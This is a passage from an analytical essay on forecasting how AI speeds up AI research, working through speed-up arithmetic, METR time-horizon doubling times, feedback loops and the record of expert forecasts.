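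| Horizon on real research tasks | length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models can handle | near 15 minutes throughout, on Naam's reading |

The first three can all be accurate. Code that runs 52 times faster doesn't make the person who needed it 52 times more productive, because writing fast training code is only one part of the job. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

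$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 26% | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, and that work used to take 26% of the time, research would go 35% faster, which is a large gain but well short of a doubling. Improving the speed-up from 3 times to 52 times hardly changes the total in the top row but more than triples it in the bottom row. The same progress on a benchmark could therefore have little effect on research now and a large effect later, once AI covers most of the work.

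The 26% may also include work that nobody would have done before. If people still do their usual 100 units of work and Claude adds 35, Claude's share is also 26%. Anthropic would then benefit from some extra experiments without saving any of its researchers' time. It also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, which adds another source of error. The company could estimate how much slower particular projects would have been without Claude, ideally by withholding it from some of them at random.

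Two published values are also too few to forecast the share reliably. A straight line through them would put it at about 51% by February 2027. If the odds grew by the same factor as before, counting the first value as 1%, the share would reach about 92% by then. If the share itself grew by the same factor as before, it would pass 100% before the end of 2026.

Naam's reading is harder to reconcile with the rest, since METR's tests put the time horizon of recent models at many hours. Part of the difference could come from the success rate required. METR's usual figure requires success only half the time, and a stricter measure would give a much shorter horizon for the same model. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, one that has a 50% chance of finishing 16 hours of work has an 80% chance of finishing about 5 hours and a 99% chance of finishing only 14 minutes.

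That can't explain why one horizon grows and the other doesn't, because under this assumption all horizons would double together. Real research tasks may depend more on things METR's tasks leave out, such as knowledge of a company's code and past experiments, or judgement about what counts as a useful answer. The agents Lange and colleagues tested had evaluators and written task descriptions, so their scores could rise even if models made no progress on the less well-defined parts of a researcher's work. A flat trend at one company could also reflect a change in the tasks its staff hand over. If they give newer models harder work, the measured horizon can stay the same while the models improve.

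### Doubling times

METR's time horizons are the usual basis for forecasting when AI will be able to carry out longer projects. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Suppose that the horizon starts at 16 hours, or two working days:

| Doubling time | Time until the horizon is a working month (160 hours) | Time until it is a working year (2,000 hours) |
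|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 131 days | 14 months | 30 months |
| 196 days | 21 months | 45 months |

The choice of starting year for the trend changes the forecast by about a factor of two. Progress seems to have sped up, which is a reason to prefer recent data, but a shorter period includes fewer models. Later estimates from several groups are about four months, close to the middle row.

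Errors in the horizon itself matter relatively little. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent models' values by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. A bigger problem is that METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so both columns of the table lie entirely outside the range it can measure well.

The horizon forecast also applies only to well-defined tasks. A model that completes half of all well-defined month-long programming projects might still choose the wrong project. And if a laboratory can't use a result that is wrong half the time, it will have to wait longer. Under the equal-risk assumption above, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about 1.6 doublings later, which is five months at the fastest of the three rates and ten at the slowest.

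### Feedback from faster research

A constant doubling time may turn out to be too cautious if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose that an improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement a fraction f as large, which produces another in turn. The total is then

$$1+f+f^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times the original improvement. If f is 0.2, feedback adds 25% to the original gain. At 0.5 it doubles the gain, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

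Forecasts are therefore very sensitive to f when it is large. Estimating f as 0.8 when its true value is 0.9 halves the predicted total gain. The fraction probably won't stay constant. It could rise as AI covers more of the work, as in the bottom row of the table on speed-ups, or fall as the easier improvements run out.

The measures from Anthropic don't determine f. The training-code result shows a large gain on one part of the loop, but the overall pace, which is closer to the quantity in the formula, hasn't doubled for a sustained period. Feedback could still be large enough to matter. Research that went 35% faster would shorten a doubling time of 120 days to 89, a difference as large as the one between the four-month estimates and METR's fastest estimate. A change of that size would be hard to detect in a trend based on a few new models a year.

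The historical trend already includes some feedback, because researchers used AI to write code while building the recent models. Adding a further speed-up to the 89-day trend is justified only if AI contributes more than it did during the period the trend covers.

### Forecasts that were too low

Sceptics who expect progress to stop also have to extrapolate, and their recent record isn't good. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

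Progress is easiest on benchmarks because they give quick scores, so experts may have been too pessimistic about benchmarks without being too pessimistic about science as a whole. But similar pessimism also proved wrong on a small scale in much more open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering better than most of the surveyed collaborators had expected.

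The weaknesses Yamada and colleagues list for their own system include undeveloped ideas, code that implements ideas incorrectly, a lack of rigour, duplicated figures and invented citations. By 2026, agents with newer models implemented ideas incorrectly much less often, but novelty remained weak. A 2025 forecast that treated all of these weaknesses as permanent would have been wrong within about a year, and a forecast that they would all disappear together would also have been wrong.

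A plateau in scores can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Paper scores might be levelling off because of the reviewer rather than the research, since a reviewer that can't recognise an excellent paper will give it the same score as a good one. Many systems in these comparisons, including Su and colleagues' web-search agents, are also less than two years old, so a plateau in one workflow may only mean that its harness no longer suits the newest models.

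Automation may also speed up the slow experiments that limit the pace of research. Yamada and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to any field where machines can run the experiments, and they point to rapid progress in automated chemistry laboratories. In the example of the ten-week cycle, instant planning and analysis alone made research a quarter faster. If automation also cut the laboratory work from eight weeks to two, the cycle would take two weeks instead of ten, making research five times as fast.
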